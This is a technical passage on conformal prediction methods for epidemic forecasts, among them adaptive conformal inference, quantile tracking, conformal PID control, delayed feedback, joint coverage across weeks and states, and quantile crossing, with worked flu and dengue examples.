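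The alternatives to conformal prediction have the same limit. The thesis used Bayesian neural networks, and the model uncertainty of its most accurate network did not grow with the forecast horizon as it should have, so the way the network draws its samples had to be changed. A parametric model can also be wrong about future transmission. In the turning-point example, the negative binomial model's 90% interval for a forecast of 200 runs from 106 to 317. It would contain only about 23% of the outcomes, compared with 36% for the conformal interval. Both intervals are based on the same wrong forecast, so the difference in coverage comes only from their upper limits.

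A parametric model needs equations and a distribution of counts around the mean that are correct or close to correct, but it doesn't need the counts to be stationary. An SEIR model, for example, can describe a wave ten times larger than any on record. Split conformal prediction can correct for a wrong distribution, such as that of the Poisson model whose 95% intervals contained a third of outcomes, but it needs the scores to behave in the future as they did during calibration. Some conformal methods, such as block permutations and EnbPI, also need a consistent model, which brings their assumptions closer to those of a parametric model.

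A modeller can also allow for changes that have not yet happened, for example with a random walk in transmission that widens the intervals before any large error has occurred. Past errors alone cannot provide this information, but a conformal method can use it by dividing each error by the model's predicted width. If errors double at the start of a wave and the predicted width doubles too, the scaled errors keep the same distribution and the old threshold is still appropriate. If the predicted width does not change, the scaled errors double and the interval is too narrow.

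## Intervals that adjust to their own recent misses

Online conformal methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success, so that coverage meets the target over the long run. They don't guarantee a stated probability for next week's interval. This long-run guarantee holds without exchangeability or a stable process, even if an opponent picks the counts to make the intervals fail.

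### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed the first such method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The forecaster builds a conformal interval from past scores but replaces the fixed miss rate α with an adjustable level α_t. The interval for week t uses the 1−α_t quantile of the past scores. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster updates the level:

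$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.0955, and the next interval is wider. A success raises it to 0.1005. Nine successes undo one miss, so the level stays constant on average only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

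The proof of long-run coverage adds up the updates over T weeks:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{err}_t-\alpha)=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the number of misses beyond the expected number. It can be large only if the level has moved far, and the level cannot move far. Below 0, the interval is infinite, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, which keeps the level between −γ and 1+γ. Dividing by T gives

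$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

For γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the right side is 181/T. The bound therefore places no limit on the coverage error for the first three and a half years of weekly forecasts, and it takes 174 years to shrink to 2 percentage points. It is this loose mainly because it allows for overcoverage. The number of misses beyond those expected at the target rate cannot exceed (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21, but over one year that still allows coverage to fall 40 percentage points below the target.

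A larger step size tightens the bound and makes infinite intervals common. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row take the miscoverage level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next interval includes every possible count. Empty intervals arise in the same way when nominal coverage is low. For a 10% interval, the narrowest that FluSight collects, two successes in a row take the miscoverage level from 0.9 to 1.08.

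Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range that chance would produce. The coverage of fixed-level intervals strayed far from 90% on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A large step can make ACI's intervals infinite. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023), ACI with γ = 0.1 and an autoregressive forecaster covered 90.0% of outcomes on Amazon share prices, but at least half of its intervals were infinite.

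### Quantile tracking

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the threshold for the score directly. If q is the threshold, the interval contains every count whose score is at most q, and the update is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

where η is the learning rate, in the same units as the score. They usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score. In the earlier example with 19 past forecasts, the largest absolute log error was 0.60 and the 90% threshold was 0.42. That gives η = 0.06, so a miss raises the threshold by 0.054 and a success lowers it by 0.006. The table follows a tracker through five weeks in which a wave begins. The base forecaster simply predicts last week's count.

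| Week | Forecast | Threshold | Interval | Outcome | Log error | Result | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.420 | 132 to 304 | 230 | 0.140 | covered | 0.414 |
| 2 | 230 | 0.414 | 153 to 347 | 360 | 0.448 | missed | 0.468 |
| 3 | 360 | 0.468 | 226 to 574 | 590 | 0.494 | missed | 0.522 |
| 4 | 590 | 0.522 | 351 to 994 | 900 | 0.422 | covered | 0.516 |
| 5 | 900 | 0.516 | 538 to 1,507 | 1,000 | 0.105 | covered | 0.510 |

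With a fixed threshold of 0.42, the interval in week 4 would have ended at 897 and missed the outcome of 900.

The guarantee follows from the same kind of sum as before. Suppose that all scores lie between −b and b and the threshold starts at zero. A threshold above b always covers, so it falls, and a threshold below −b always misses, so it rises. The threshold therefore stays within b + η of zero, and

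$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{err}_t-\alpha)\right|\le\frac{b+\eta}{\eta T}$$

The forecaster does not need to know b to run the method. With η = 0.1b, the bound is 11/T, so over one year of weekly forecasts, coverage is guaranteed only to be within 21 percentage points of the target. Lowering the bound to 2 points takes 550 weeks, or more than ten years. Over a flu season of about 30 weeks, the bound is 37 points, so a 90% interval might cover only 53% of outcomes. Researchers usually test such methods on much longer series. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) cites simulation studies with 2,000 and 6,000 observations, and collecting 2,000 weekly observations would take 38 years.

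Coverage is usually better than the bound because the threshold seldom moves across its full range. The share of misses minus the target share is exactly (q_{T+1} − q_1)/(ηT). In the table this is 0.090/0.30 = 0.30, which matches two misses in five weeks (40%) against a target of 10%. If the threshold ends a season where it began, the intervals covered exactly 90% of that season's outcomes.

Because of this exactness, the tracker can produce empty intervals for small areas. If a county has no admissions for months and the model correctly predicts zero, every error is zero and the threshold falls until it is negative. The interval is then empty and misses. From then on, one weekly interval in ten is empty, although an interval containing only zero would always cover the outcome. A forecaster can publish the point forecast instead of an empty interval, which can only raise coverage.

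### Error integration and the scorecaster

Quantile tracking responds in proportion to the number of excess misses so far. Error integration allows other responses:

$$q_{t+1}=r_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)\Big)$$

The function r must saturate, meaning that it is at least b once the sum reaches c·h(t) and at most −b once the sum falls to −c·h(t). Here c is a constant, and h is a function that never decreases but grows more slowly than t. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the coverage error is then at most (c·h(T) + 1)/T. Quantile tracking is the special case r(x) = ηx, with h = b and c = 1/η. Unlike the bound for a fixed η, this result also covers their practice of tying η to recent scores.

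Their usual choice is a tangent function,

$$r_t(x)=K\tan\!\left(\frac{x\log t}{C\,t}\right)$$

which responds gently to a few excess misses and steeply to many. They define it as infinite once its argument passes π/2. This gives long-run coverage even if the scores have no upper limit, but it brings infinite intervals back. With C = 0.5, the threshold becomes infinite after ten misses in the first 30 weeks, when the expected number is three.

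Integration helps most when the learning rate is too low. When a neural network forecast Google share prices and the learning rate η was 1% of the largest recent score, tracking alone covered 81.7% of outcomes and once missed 106 days in a row. Adding the tangent integrator raised coverage to 89.7% and cut the longest run of misses to 10 days.

Both components react only after a miss. The third component, the scorecaster, is a second model that predicts the next threshold from past data, such as recent errors in other states:

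$$q_{t+1}=\hat q_{t+1}+r_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)\Big)$$

Together the three form conformal PID control, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of an engineering controller. The scorecaster can be any model, including the SPCI method described earlier, which predicts the next error from the latest ones. A poor scorecaster adds noise and makes the intervals wider or less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues found examples of this in their stock data.

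The main theorem on conformal PID control guarantees long-run coverage with any scorecaster, provided that the scores and the scorecaster's predictions all lie between −b/2 and b/2 and r saturates at b. The bound b may be infinite. The proof subtracts the scorecaster's prediction from both the threshold and the score. The shifted scores lie between −b and b, so the result for error integration applies to them.

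Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, left the scorecaster out of their comparison because, they write, using one "breaks the theoretical coverage guarantee". As a general statement this contradicts the theorem, but it is true when the theorem's conditions fail. For example, if a scorecaster's prediction falls by 0.1 every week and the only correction is the linear one with η = 0.06, the correction can rise by at most 0.054 a week, so the threshold eventually falls below zero and every interval after that misses. A tangent integrator would eventually become infinite and restore coverage.

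Li and Rodríguez's own method similarly adds a running correction for coverage errors to a neural network's predicted threshold. Their coverage theorem assumes that this correction stays bounded, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues derive coverage from the saturation condition.

### Choosing the learning rate

A simple example shows how η affects coverage during a surge. Suppose the absolute log error is 0.15 in quiet weeks and 0.5 in surge weeks, and each ten-week surge is followed by 60 quiet weeks. A tracker with η = 0.06 enters the surge with a threshold of 0.15. It misses the first seven weeks, until the threshold passes 0.5, and covers the remaining three. The threshold then takes all 60 quiet weeks to return to 0.15. With η = 0.3, the tracker misses three surge weeks and four quiet ones. Both trackers miss seven weeks in 70, so both have exactly 90% coverage, but the slower one covers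 30% of surge weeks and the faster one covers 70%. The faster tracker leaves the surge with a threshold of 0.75, which gives a forecast of 200 an interval of 95 to 423.

Coverage alone therefore cannot identify the better rate. Most methods that choose the rate automatically use the pinball loss. For a 90% interval with threshold q and score s, this loss is 0.9(s − q) after a miss and 0.1(q − s) after a success. If the interval extends q admissions either side of the forecast, its interval score equals 2/α times the pinball loss plus twice the forecast's absolute error. That error does not depend on q, so the q that minimises the pinball loss also minimises the interval score. Quantile tracking takes one gradient descent step on the pinball loss each week.

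Regret is the total pinball loss minus the loss of the best fixed threshold, chosen in hindsight. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, show why a method needs to control both regret and coverage. If 50% intervals alternate between a single point and the whole number line, their coverage is right but their regret is infinite. If the outcome is always 1, the forecast is always 0 and the threshold is always 0.99, regret is tiny but every interval misses.

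They review four methods that reduce the dependence on a single rate:

- Aggregated ACI runs copies of ACI with different step sizes and combines their intervals.
- Fully adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès's *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also runs several candidate step sizes and favours those with low recent loss.
- Scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD) divides each step by the square root of the sum of squared past gradients. Its steps shrink as the record grows, which steadies the intervals but slows the response to a wave in a later season.
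- Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) keeps starting new copies of SF-OGD with limited lifetimes, so some copies always have short histories and large steps. It targets strongly adaptive regret, the largest regret over any window of a given length.

These methods still need candidate rates or other settings. Universal Portfolio online conformal prediction (UP-OCP), published in 2026, needs none. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, describe it as a betting game. The method starts with wealth of 1, bets on further misses if misses have been too frequent, and sets the threshold to the bet multiplied by its current wealth. The bet is

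$$\beta_t=\frac{\lambda_t-\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\text{misses so far}+\frac12}{t}$$

Each success reduces wealth by a fraction αβ, and each miss increases it by a fraction (1−α)β. For a 90% target, the threshold is 4.44 in the first week, 0.93 after one success and 0.34 after two. If the scores are log errors, the first interval around a forecast of 200 runs from 3 to about 17,000, but the third is narrower than the split conformal interval. The method has no rate to tune, but its first thresholds depend on the units of the score.

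### Late and revised outcomes

The updates so far assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. A four-week-ahead forecast gets its feedback four weeks later, after three more forecasts have gone out. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, handle this by updating the threshold with whichever error has just become known:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(\text{err}_{t-D}-\alpha)$$

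For a four-week horizon, D is 3. Their paper proves that long-run coverage holds under any fixed delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the threshold can overshoot because several forecasts go out before an update takes effect. In the surge example with η = 0.06, the delayed tracker misses all ten surge weeks. Because the misses register late, the threshold keeps rising after the surge ends and peaks at 0.67 in the fourth quiet week.

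Another approach runs four copies of the method, each forecasting every fourth week, so that each copy has received its last outcome before it forecasts again. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) recommends this for delayed data. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that ACI with a delayed update splits into interleaved sequences of this kind. Each copy covers only two or three weeks of a ten-week surge. In the example, the intervals still miss all ten weeks, but no threshold rises above 0.312.

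Separate copies weaken the guarantee more than a single delayed tracker does. Each of the four copies has a quarter of the data, so with η = 0.1b the bound of 11/T becomes 44/T, or 85 percentage points after a year. In a single tracker, the delay only lets the threshold overshoot b by up to four steps instead of one, so the bound is (b + 4η)/(ηT), which is 14/T, or 27 points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar result for ACI, in which the delay multiplies only the overshoot terms.

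Whether late feedback is useful depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by a memory length, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 0.37. For an autoregression with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks, the memory is 4.5 weeks, and errors four weeks apart still have a correlation of 0.41. With a weekly correlation of 0.5, the memory is 1.4 weeks and the correlation after four weeks is only 0.06, so the tracker mostly reacts to noise. In their simulations of 7,000 steps, the ratio of delay to memory explained interval scores well for autoregressive errors, but less well when the error variance changed over time or the process switched between regimes.

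Revisions are a separate problem because they can turn a success into a miss. For example, the dengue week with 90 cases at first report had 100 in the final count. If the interval ended at 95, the tracker recorded a success and lowered its threshold by 0.006, when it should have raised it by 0.054. The guarantee then applies to the provisional counts, not the final ones. Waiting for final counts would restore the guarantee for them but would add nearly 14 weeks of delay for the average dengue series. A forecaster could instead update on the provisional count and add the missing 0.06 when the revision arrives. The summed updates would then match what the final counts require, but the intervals issued before the revision would still be too narrow.

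### Misses that fall in surges

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls long-run coverage a weaker guarantee than the usual one. The main objection is that a method can achieve it by covering too often in quiet weeks and missing in surges. Bharti and colleagues point out that if a group makes up a share α of the data, a method can miss every member of it and still have the right overall coverage. A 90% interval could therefore miss all of the five busiest weeks of each year. This can happen even without an opponent. In the surge example, ordinary quantile tracking covered all quiet weeks but only 30% of surge weeks, and repeating the cycle for a century would not change those rates.

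Regret bounds rule out absurd solutions such as alternating between a point and the whole number line, but they don't rule out the slow tracker. Its total pinball loss over a 70-week cycle is 2.29, only 9% more than the 2.10 of the best fixed threshold, 0.5, which covers every week. The gap is small because the tracker's narrower intervals in many quiet weeks offset most of the loss from its misses. Strongly adaptive regret does expose the failure, because over the ten surge weeks alone the tracker's loss is 1.19 and the loss of a 0.5 threshold is zero.

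A guarantee for each kind of week answers the objection more directly. Bharti and colleagues extend the betting method to groups that the forecaster defines in advance, such as weeks in which admissions grew over the previous fortnight. Their method, POGO, runs one betting game per group and adds up the resulting thresholds for the groups to which a week belongs. For a group with T_j weeks out of T, the coverage error is at most

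$$\frac{1}{T_j}\left[U+\sqrt{2\,T_j\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,U}\right]$$

where U grows with the logarithms of T and of the number of groups. In simulations with 50,000 steps and 50 groups, the method generally kept every group's coverage within 3 percentage points of the target. Epidemic records are too short for such precision. With two groups, log errors below 1 and ten years of weekly forecasts, of which 104 are growth weeks, U is about 10.5 and the bound is 24 points. After one year with ten growth weeks, it exceeds 100 points.

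The methods in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) never let the number of misses exceed αt after t forecasts. A 90% interval is therefore not allowed to miss in its first nine weeks, and without assumptions, guaranteeing this requires intervals that include every possible count. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the paper uses four copies of the method, each with its own limit, so the first permitted miss comes after week 36, when a flu season is already over. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a less strict remedy, an integrator that sums errors only over a recent window, so that a good record from past years cannot offset a bad month.

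If conditions change slowly, ACI also comes close to the target in individual weeks. El Halabi and Brandt extend a result of Gibbs and Candès for a stationary process with hidden states. Let M be the probability of a miss in a given week, and α* the level that would make it exactly α. With a delay of τ weeks,

$$\mathbb E\big[(M-\alpha)^2\big]\le\frac{L(1+\gamma)}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big|\alpha^*_{t+\tau}-\alpha^*_t\big|+\frac{L\gamma}{2}$$

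where L limits how fast the miss probability changes with the level. Even if L is 1 and the ideal level moves by only 0.001 on average over the delay, the best step size leaves a bound of 0.046, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21 percentage points. At the start of a wave, the ideal level moves much further.

Adjusting an interval after it misses cannot prevent the first misses. To cover the start of a surge, the interval has to widen before the errors grow. That requires either a scorecaster, which is a model that predicts upcoming errors, or errors scaled by the base model's predicted spread, provided that spread rises early enough.

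## Many horizons, places and quantile levels at once

Each interval so far has concerned one place, one week and one nominal level. A full FluSight submission for hospital admissions covers 53 areas, four weeks and 23 quantile levels, or 4,876 numbers every Wednesday. In *FluSight 2025-2026*, CDC also invites forecasts of the week and height of the peak in admissions. The peak depends on many weeks together, as do many decisions. For example, a hospital that hires temporary staff for a month wants to know whether admissions will stay within capacity in all four weeks.

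### Covering four weeks together

Joint coverage over horizons is the probability that every week's outcome falls inside its interval. If four weekly intervals each have 90% coverage, each misses with probability 10%. The probability of at least one miss is then at most 4 × 10% = 40%, so joint coverage could be as low as 60%.

The Bonferroni correction guards against this worst case by dividing the permitted miss rate by the number of intervals. For 90% joint coverage over four weeks, each weekly interval can miss at most 2.5% of the time, so it needs 97.5% coverage.

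| How misses in the four weeks are related | Joint coverage of four 90% intervals | Joint coverage of four 97.5% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 60% | 90% |
| Independent | 66% | 90% |
| Errors accumulate from week to week | 77% | 93% |
| All four always occur together | 90% | 97.5% |

The third row is the most realistic for an epidemic. It assumes that each week adds an independent, normally distributed shock of the same typical size to the logarithm of the count, so the error four weeks ahead is the sum of four shocks. The Bonferroni correction widens each interval by 36% on the log scale, although widening them by only 26% would give an exact 90% band.

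A forecaster with a simulation model can build a band that contains 90% of simulated paths over their full length. For each of 1,000 simulated paths, the forecaster finds the largest departure from the median in any week, measured in that week's standard deviations. Each week, the band extends above and below the median by the 900th smallest of these departures times that week's standard deviation, so it contains 900 of the 1,000 paths.

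The same paths can be used to forecast the peak. Suppose each of the four weeks has a 5% probability of more than 300 admissions. The probability that the highest week exceeds 300 could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and weekly quantiles cannot narrow that range. With simulated paths, the forecaster can estimate it by counting the paths that exceed 300 in at least one week. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022) explains that any question spanning several horizons can be answered by summing and counting over the paths in this way. CDC therefore asks teams that submit trajectories to preserve the connection between weeks, and not to draw samples from their finished quantiles.

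Joint statements from simulated paths depend on the model even more than single intervals do, because the model must also correctly describe how one week's error carries over into the next. According to *The Simulacrum* (2026), neural networks that sample one step at a time let errors build up along the path, while the joint distribution of all steps is usually too complex to model directly. The paper suggests training the network to output the band itself, which gives good joint coverage on average over the parameter values used in training. As with the Bayesian guarantee, we can infer little from this average about coverage in an epidemic unlike the simulated ones.

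### Conformal bands for a whole path

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) combines split conformal prediction with the Bonferroni correction. Its method, conformal forecasting RNNs, uses a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a series step by step and then predicts all H future values at once. The method is calibrated on m whole series from other patients or places. At each horizon, the threshold is the ⌈(m+1)(1−α/H)⌉-th smallest absolute error across those series. If the series are exchangeable, each interval misses with probability at most α/H, so the probability that at least one of the H intervals misses is at most α.

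Joint 90% coverage over four weeks takes at least 39 calibration series, compared with nine for a single 90% interval.

In one of their experiments, they forecast daily COVID-19 cases in UK local authority districts for 50 days, using 200 districts for training and 100 for calibration. The corrected intervals contained the whole 50-day path 89.7% of the time, against a target of 90%, while uncorrected 90% intervals did so 55.5% of the time. If misses had been independent from day to day, the uncorrected figure would have been about 0.5%, so errors on neighbouring days must have been strongly related. The corrected intervals had an average width of 734, compared with 137 for a network that predicted quantiles directly and covered only 15% of paths.

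But 100 calibration districts are too few for the theorem to guarantee the target coverage with finite intervals. With α/H = 0.002, the formula requires the 101st smallest of 100 errors, which doesn't exist, so any finite interval must have used a lower threshold. Using the largest error at every horizon would guarantee joint coverage of only about 50% (1 − 50/101). The 89.7% coverage is therefore encouraging, but it comes from one data set and isn't guaranteed by the theorem.

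A single score for the whole path avoids dividing α. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends scoring each past forecast by its largest error over the horizons. Errors grow with the horizon, so the forecaster first divides each one by a typical size for its horizon, fixed in advance. For log errors one to four weeks ahead, these sizes might be 0.15, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.30. A past forecast with log errors of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 then scores 1.5, because its largest scaled error is 0.45/0.30 in the fourth week. If the 18th smallest of 19 such scores is 2.0, the 90% band around a forecast of 200 for every week runs from 149 to 269 in the first week and from 110 to 364 in the fourth.

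This band needs only nine past scores and takes advantage of the dependence between weeks. The scores must still be exchangeable, but forecasts issued in successive weeks share three of their four target weeks. Two years of data contain only 26 non-overlapping paths.

Other shapes can be smaller still. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* compared Bonferroni rectangles with ellipsoids calibrated on similar past situations, in simulations with three and ten horizons. The ellipsoids had a smaller typical volume in all four settings and kept joint coverage near the target. But an ellipsoid is hard to publish because its range for week three depends on the values in weeks one and two.

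### Using one horizon's errors to adjust another's interval

Many multi-step methods aim for coverage at each step rather than jointly across all steps. *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting* (Sousa, Tomé and Moreira, 2022), for example, requires only that the interval at each step contain the observed value with probability 1−α.

Such a method can still use the dependence between horizons. Xiaoqian Wang and Rob Hyndman propose autocorrelated multistep conformal prediction (AcMCP) in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*. It keeps the quantile tracking and error integration of conformal PID control but replaces the scorecaster with a forecast of the next error.

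The error forecast uses two kinds of correlation between errors. Four-week-ahead forecasts issued one week apart share three weeks of shocks, so in the accumulating example their errors have a correlation of 0.75, which falls to zero for forecasts issued four weeks apart. A moving-average model with h−1 terms describes this pattern at horizon h. Errors from the same forecast date are also correlated, because a forecast that is too low for week two is usually too low for week three. AcMCP therefore regresses the h-week error on the errors at shorter horizons, using predicted values for those errors because they are still unknown when the forecast is issued. It averages the two error forecasts and shifts both ends of the interval accordingly.

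Wang and Hyndman prove that long-run coverage at each horizon is at least 1−α, even if both error models are poor. They state that this guarantee does not extend to all horizons together. It is also weaker at long horizons in short records. For forecasts h weeks ahead, the feedback delay alone adds 2h/n to the possible shortfall after n evaluated forecasts. With 30 forecasts, that is 7 percentage points one week ahead and 27 points four weeks ahead.

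AcMCP's intervals are often, but not always, narrower than those of PID control with a separate scorecaster for each horizon. On daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, they were 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead. In a nonlinear simulation, they were narrower two steps ahead but wider three steps ahead. Uncertainty should generally grow with the horizon, but when horizons were calibrated separately in that simulation, the three-step interval was wider than the two-step one in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for AcMCP. None of these tests used epidemic data, where turning points could change the relation between horizons.

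### Fifty states in one wave

The rank argument works for places as well as weeks. If 50 states are exchangeable and the forecaster knows the errors in 49 of them, the error in the last is equally likely to have any rank among the 50. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies this idea with a separate model for each series and calls its assumption of many similar, independent trajectories restrictive.

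In real time, nobody knows any state's outcome for next week, so the errors used for calibration have to come from earlier weeks or from places that the wave reached first. The UK experiment did not face this limit because it divided districts at random and all series covered the same dates. The errors from its calibration districts came from the same 50 days that the method was forecasting elsewhere. The wave began at different times in different districts, but a forecaster working in real time would still not have had those errors.

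Correlated misses reduce the effective sample size here too. Suppose each state's log error is the sum of a national error and a local error, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Errors in any two states then have a correlation of 0.5, and misses of a 90% interval have a correlation r of about 0.16. The equivalent number of independent series is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

For 50 states this is 5.6, and even an unlimited number of states would not exceed 1/r, or about 6.2.

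The shortage matters most when the forecaster sets the threshold. Across many waves, the correct 90% threshold in this example is 0.70. If the forecaster calibrates on a single wave in which the national error happened to be zero, the 50 errors reflect only the local scatter, and the threshold is about 0.49. In later waves, the intervals contain 76% of outcomes on average, but only 36% in a wave with a national error of 0.6, where nearly all the misses are on the same side. Adding more states would make the estimate of 0.49 more precise without moving it towards 0.70. With 50 independent series, the errors from a single wave would have reflected the full scatter.

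Pooling errors across states is still useful when waves are staggered. If forecasts for the first states to surge have large errors, a forecaster who pools can widen the intervals for the other states before those intervals miss.

### Seasons as units

A forecaster can avoid the problem of shared shocks by treating each season as one unit. If seasons are exchangeable, the rank argument then holds however strongly weeks and states depend on one another. One possible score is the season's largest scaled error over all states and weeks, which gives a band for the entire season. Another is the error of one forecast drawn at random from the season, which gives marginal coverage for a forecast chosen that way.

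When the 2025–26 challenge began, CDC's data set of hospital admissions held only five earlier seasons, from 2020–21 to 2024–25. With one score per season, the largest of the five scores gives a coverage guarantee of 5/6, or 83%, and a finite 90% interval requires at least nine seasons. The guarantee also assumes that seasons are exchangeable, which is doubtful because hardly any influenza circulated in 2020–21. Calibrating a forecast of the season's peak is limited in the same way, because each state has only one peak per season.

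### Partial pooling in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical Bayesian model shares information differently. It assumes that each state's parameter, such as its growth rate, comes from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution together with the parameters. Suppose the growth rates of states vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation τ of 0.05, and one state's own data give an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error s of 0.10. For normal distributions, the weight on the state's own estimate is

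$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}=\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.01}=0.2$$

The model's estimate is therefore 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.22, and its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.045. For a large state with a standard error of 0.02, the state's own estimate would get a weight of 86%. This is called partial pooling because each state's estimate moves towards the average by an amount that depends on how much data the state has.

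Pooled conformal calibration combines forecast errors across states without changing the base forecaster's predictions. It gives every state the same threshold, so a state that is unusually hard to predict can have low coverage while the average over states is correct. A hierarchical model can give each state its own scatter and include a national shock that affects all states in the same week. Its simulated paths then also give an interval for the national total. FluSight's trajectories do not necessarily permit this, because CDC asks teams to connect samples across weeks but does not ask them to connect samples across states. Forecast hubs that use the Hubverse software can request samples that are joint across weeks, places or both, according to *Model output* in the Hubverse documentation.

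Using a hierarchical model does not increase the number of waves observed. With five seasons, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between seasons runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times its estimate, assuming normal variation. A Bayesian forecaster can still give a finite 90% interval by using a prior that rules out extreme values, but the conformal method with seasons as units cannot. The Bayesian interval's coverage then depends substantially on the prior, and five seasons provide very little data for testing it.

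### When quantile levels cross

Quantiles should rise with their level. If a forecaster's 95% quantile is 317 admissions and the 97.5% quantile is 304, the forecast gives a 97.5% probability to at most 304 admissions but only 95% to at most 317, which is impossible. Hubverse's *Check that quantile and cdf output type values of model output data* tests every submission for such decreases, and Li and Rodríguez report that CDC does not accept forecasts with them. Li and Rodríguez call a set of intervals distributionally consistent if each interval lies inside every interval with a higher nominal level.

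Quantiles read off one predictive distribution cannot cross. Split conformal intervals that use the same scores cannot cross either, because a higher coverage level uses a threshold at least as far up the sorted list of scores. Quantiles can cross when online methods adjust each level separately.

For example, suppose ACI runs with a step size of 0.1 for a 90% and a 95% interval, starting at miss levels of 0.10 and 0.05. The next outcome falls outside the 90% interval but inside the 95% interval. The 90% interval's level therefore drops by 0.09 to 0.01, while the 95% interval's level rises by 0.005 to 0.055. The next week, the nominal 90% interval uses the 99% quantile of past scores and the 95% interval uses the 94.5% quantile, so the two cross. With a step size of 0.005, one such outcome would not make them cross.

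Li and Rodríguez tested several methods at 11 levels and counted a forecast as consistent only if all 11 intervals were in order. This measure is strict, since only 11% of forecasts would pass if each of the ten neighbouring pairs were independently in order 80% of the time. Conformal PID control without its scorecaster produced consistent sets in 0% of its influenza forecasts. Li and Rodríguez attribute its frequent crossings to its error integrator, which makes larger and more frequent adjustments than ACI.

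### What sorting costs

The usual fix is to sort the thresholds so that the smallest gets the lowest level. Sorting cannot worsen the WIS. If the 80% interval extends 50 admissions on either side of the forecast and the 90% interval extends only 40, swapping the two widths lowers the combined pinball loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1 admission, whatever the outcome.

Sorting the thresholds can damage coverage, however. Suppose absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 100 admissions. The threshold for a 40% interval is 20 or 60 with equal probability, and the threshold for a 60% interval is independently 40 or 80 with equal probability. Before sorting, both intervals have the right average coverage. Sorting always assigns the smaller threshold to the 40% interval, which lowers its average threshold to 35 and raises the 60% interval's to 65. The intervals then cover 35% and 65% of outcomes.

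In Li and Rodríguez's tests on data from computer servers, the coverage of conformal PID control was close to the nominal levels before sorting. After sorting, intervals below the 50% level covered too few outcomes and those above it covered too many.

### Neural conformal control

Li and Rodríguez's own method, neural conformal control, is meant to prevent crossing in the first place. It trains a network to predict the thresholds for all levels from past scores, thresholds and misses. The network can also use other data, such as web searches for flu symptoms or conditions in neighbouring regions. One network serves every region and horizon, taking both as inputs, so what it learns elsewhere can improve the thresholds for a region with a short record.

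The network outputs a threshold for the lowest level and a non-negative increment for each higher one, so adding up the increments puts the thresholds in order. A running correction then raises or lowers each threshold according to the recent miss rate at that level, which can undo the ordering. For example, if the thresholds start at 0.30 for the 80% interval and 0.40 for the 90% interval, corrections of +0.12 and −0.01 change them to 0.42 and 0.39.

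Two further steps encourage consistency between levels. During training, a monotonicity loss penalises any decrease in the corrected thresholds from one level to the next. At forecast time, the network also learns a small adjustment for each level and repeats the process until the share of consistent sets reaches a value the user has chosen. Removing either step reduced consistency in tests, and the design does not guarantee consistency even with both.

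Training also includes a coverage loss, which favours covering the next outcome if the recent miss rate is above α and missing it otherwise. This keeps average coverage near the target at each level, but it offers no protection in a surge that follows a run of covered outcomes, because the loss then favours a miss. A pinball loss on the same thresholds has the opposite effect when the error is large.

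## Recalibrating a model's forecasts on its past errors

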